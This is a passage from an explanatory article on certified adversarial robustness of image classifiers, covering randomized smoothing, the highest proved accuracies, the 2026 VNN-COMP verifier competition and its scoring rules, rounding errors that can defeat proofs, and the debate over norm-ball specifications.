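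The strongest versions first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and then label them with an ordinary classifier. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), this approach has produced the best L2 results, although errors in the model's noise estimates reduce accuracy somewhat. The approach is also slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster on ImageNet but certifies fewer images than the diffusion-based methods. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network.

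On large photographs, statistical certificates cover larger perturbations than deterministic ones. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 1.5, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4% at a distance of 1. On CIFAR-10 it reports 44.3% at 0.75. These figures are higher than those of every other method in the paper's comparison, which may not have included the best diffusion-based methods.

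### The highest proved accuracies

The table lists the highest deterministic results in this recent work. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | ReLU, MTL-IBP training |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 40.39% | 54.84% | SortNet |
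| TinyImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | 28.35% | 41.89% | ReLU, MTL-IBP training |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | LipNeXt |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | LipNeXt |

The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 used extra training pictures from a generative model.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network on RobustBench scores far higher than SortNet, but its robust accuracy of 73.71% is measured only with attacks, not proven. A user who needs a proof at this perturbation size has to accept a network that misclassifies almost half of all unperturbed images.

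Some images without a certificate may only need more computing time. The first and third rows of the table come from a set of six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe. With 10,000 images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%. Because 14.33% of images were undecided, the wider network could still be the more robust of the two.

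### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on rented machines of equal price. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof and 10 for a valid counterexample. It gets nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points if it is wrong. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so that large benchmarks don't dominate the total.

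The organisers can check counterexamples but not proofs, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof that nobody refutes gets full points. Given the penalty, guessing "proved" raises a tool's expected score only if the guess goes unrefuted more than 93.75% of the time, so it is a bad strategy on most benchmarks. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

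The main track had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum of 2,400 points. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0, followed by a new tool, Vibecheck, with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI programming agent, Claude Code, write Vibecheck over two months, and none of the tool's answers was marked wrong. Stony Brook's older, hand-written tool, nnenum, came eleventh.

In 2025, under the same points system, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT were the top three in a ranking of only seven tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT fell to fourth in 2026 because of 94 wrong answers on two benchmarks. If those answers had scored zero instead of −150 each, it would have finished with about 1,866 points, ahead of PyRAT.

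For the image benchmarks, the table gives the number of proofs followed by the number of counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 88 + 31 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 75 + 35 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 18 | 18 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 15 + 0 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 + 0 | 111 + 0 | 70 + 0 |
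| Certified training | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 6 + 10 |

The people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems for their difficulty, so these counts are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that plain linear bounds could certify. The networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million weights, and the time limit was 100 seconds. The certified training problems come from the six networks with 2,994 timeouts, and 18 of the 60 are ones α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

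α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG16, which has 138 million weights and is the largest image classifier in the competition. But some of these problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 values, so solving them all doesn't mean that VGG16 resists ordinary attacks. The vision transformers are tiny, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the image, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. Even at a budget of 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 transformer problems unsolved.

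Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weak evidence that it can verify transformers. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which an attack could find an adversarial example, so a false proof would probably go undetected. ACT came tenth overall, proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 problems, and gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

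SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows what branch and bound adds. It runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner, but no proofs. On SoundnessBench, whose designers had planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, it found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. Even α,β-CROWN, the best verifier, gave one wrong answer in the main track, on this benchmark.

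### When rounding defeats a proof

A proof usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it with rounded numbers. Suppose someone changes the two-pixel network so that the first ReLU receives x1 + x2 + 5,000,000 and the next layer subtracts 5,000,000. In exact arithmetic the network's output is the same as before, and the proof for a budget of 0.15 still holds.

Near five million, however, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.5 apart. For the original image, x1 + x2 is 1.0, which rounding leaves unchanged, and A wins by 1.0 to 0.6. For (0.45, 0.25), the sum is 0.7. The computer stores 5,000,000.5, and after the subtraction A's logit is 0.5. B's logit is 0.6, so B wins. The image is an adversarial example, even though it is within the budget covered by the proof.

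The outcome also depends on the order of the additions. If the program adds the two pixels to the large constant one at a time, A's logit is 1.0 and the network again chooses A. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a constant, but a dishonest supplier could plant one in a network before offering it for verification. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding matters mainly for images where two labels are almost tied. The verifier's own rounding is a separate risk, as it was for Reluplex. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for it when it runs on an ordinary processor.

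Rounding also complicates the scoring of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the problem's limits by up to a small tolerance. At a budget of 0.1999, A's margin in the two-pixel network is always at least 0.0002, so a proof is correct. But a tool allowed to exceed the budget by 0.0002 can set x2 to 0.1999, where B wins. Under a rule with that tolerance, both the proof and the counterexample would count as correct.

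In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers then ran the network on it with fixed software versions and sorted the results:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150.
- If the output breaks the property only when given a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but it doesn't count against anyone's proof.
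- Any other counterexample is wrong and costs the tool 150 points.

The stricter check may explain most of NeuralSAT's penalties. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the two leading tools each found 662 valid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 573 valid ones and 86 wrong answers, for a total of 659, close to the leaders' 662. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule doesn't remove the underlying problem. The reference run also uses rounded numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may still depend on the software.

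### The objection to norm balls

Almost all these certificates cover a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of a given one. Critics object that real attacks and accidents aren't confined to such a limit. For example, a sticker could cover 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image and change each of their 75 values by 0.5. That change has an L∞ norm 16 times the usual limit of 8/255 and an L2 norm of 4.3, about ten times the largest CIFAR-10 budget in the table of deterministic proofs. Rotating an image by a few degrees can turn black pixels white along every edge. No certificate in that table covers either change.

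Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem, because an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no sensible classifier should give that grey square the label of whichever picture it came from. A useful specification would include large changes that preserve a picture's meaning and exclude smaller ones that destroy it.

Verifiers can already handle some changes of this kind if a few numbers describe them. One benchmark in the competition attaches a generative model to an MNIST classifier. The generative model slants a digit by an amount that depends on its input, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier is right for a range of such inputs. Six tools solved all 72 problems. The proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generative model can produce, so their value depends on how well it represents real ones.

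Another benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. Its designers compute the range of values that each pixel can take as the camera moves, and the verifier checks every combination of values in those ranges. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. They may be this small partly because treating each pixel's range separately also allows many pictures that no camera position could produce, just as intervals combined two incompatible values of x1.

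Each certificate also applies to a particular image. A certified accuracy of 66% on test photographs is a good estimate for new photographs from the same source, but it guarantees nothing about any one of them. A system can compute a certificate for each image it receives. If that image is certified for a budget ε, every picture within ε of it gets the same label. This includes the original if an attacker changed it by no more than ε. An attacker who exceeds the budget can still succeed, even if the altered image has a certificate. In the two-pixel network, (0.6, 0.1) is an adversarial version of (0.6, 0.4), and it is certified for label B at any budget below 0.1.

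Defenders of norm balls reply that failing the test is informative, because shifting each pixel's brightness by a few steps is among the mildest changes to a picture. A network that can't handle it, they argue, is not robust in any broader sense. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but passing shows little about broader robustness, since resistance to L∞ changes did not carry over to fog or L1 attacks.

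The competition's traffic-sign benchmark has 45 problems on networks whose weights are only +1 or −1 in most layers, a design meant for cars with little computing power. The L∞ budgets are 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in brightness steps out of 255. No tool proved robustness in any of the problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, at least nine of which must have used a budget of 3 or less.
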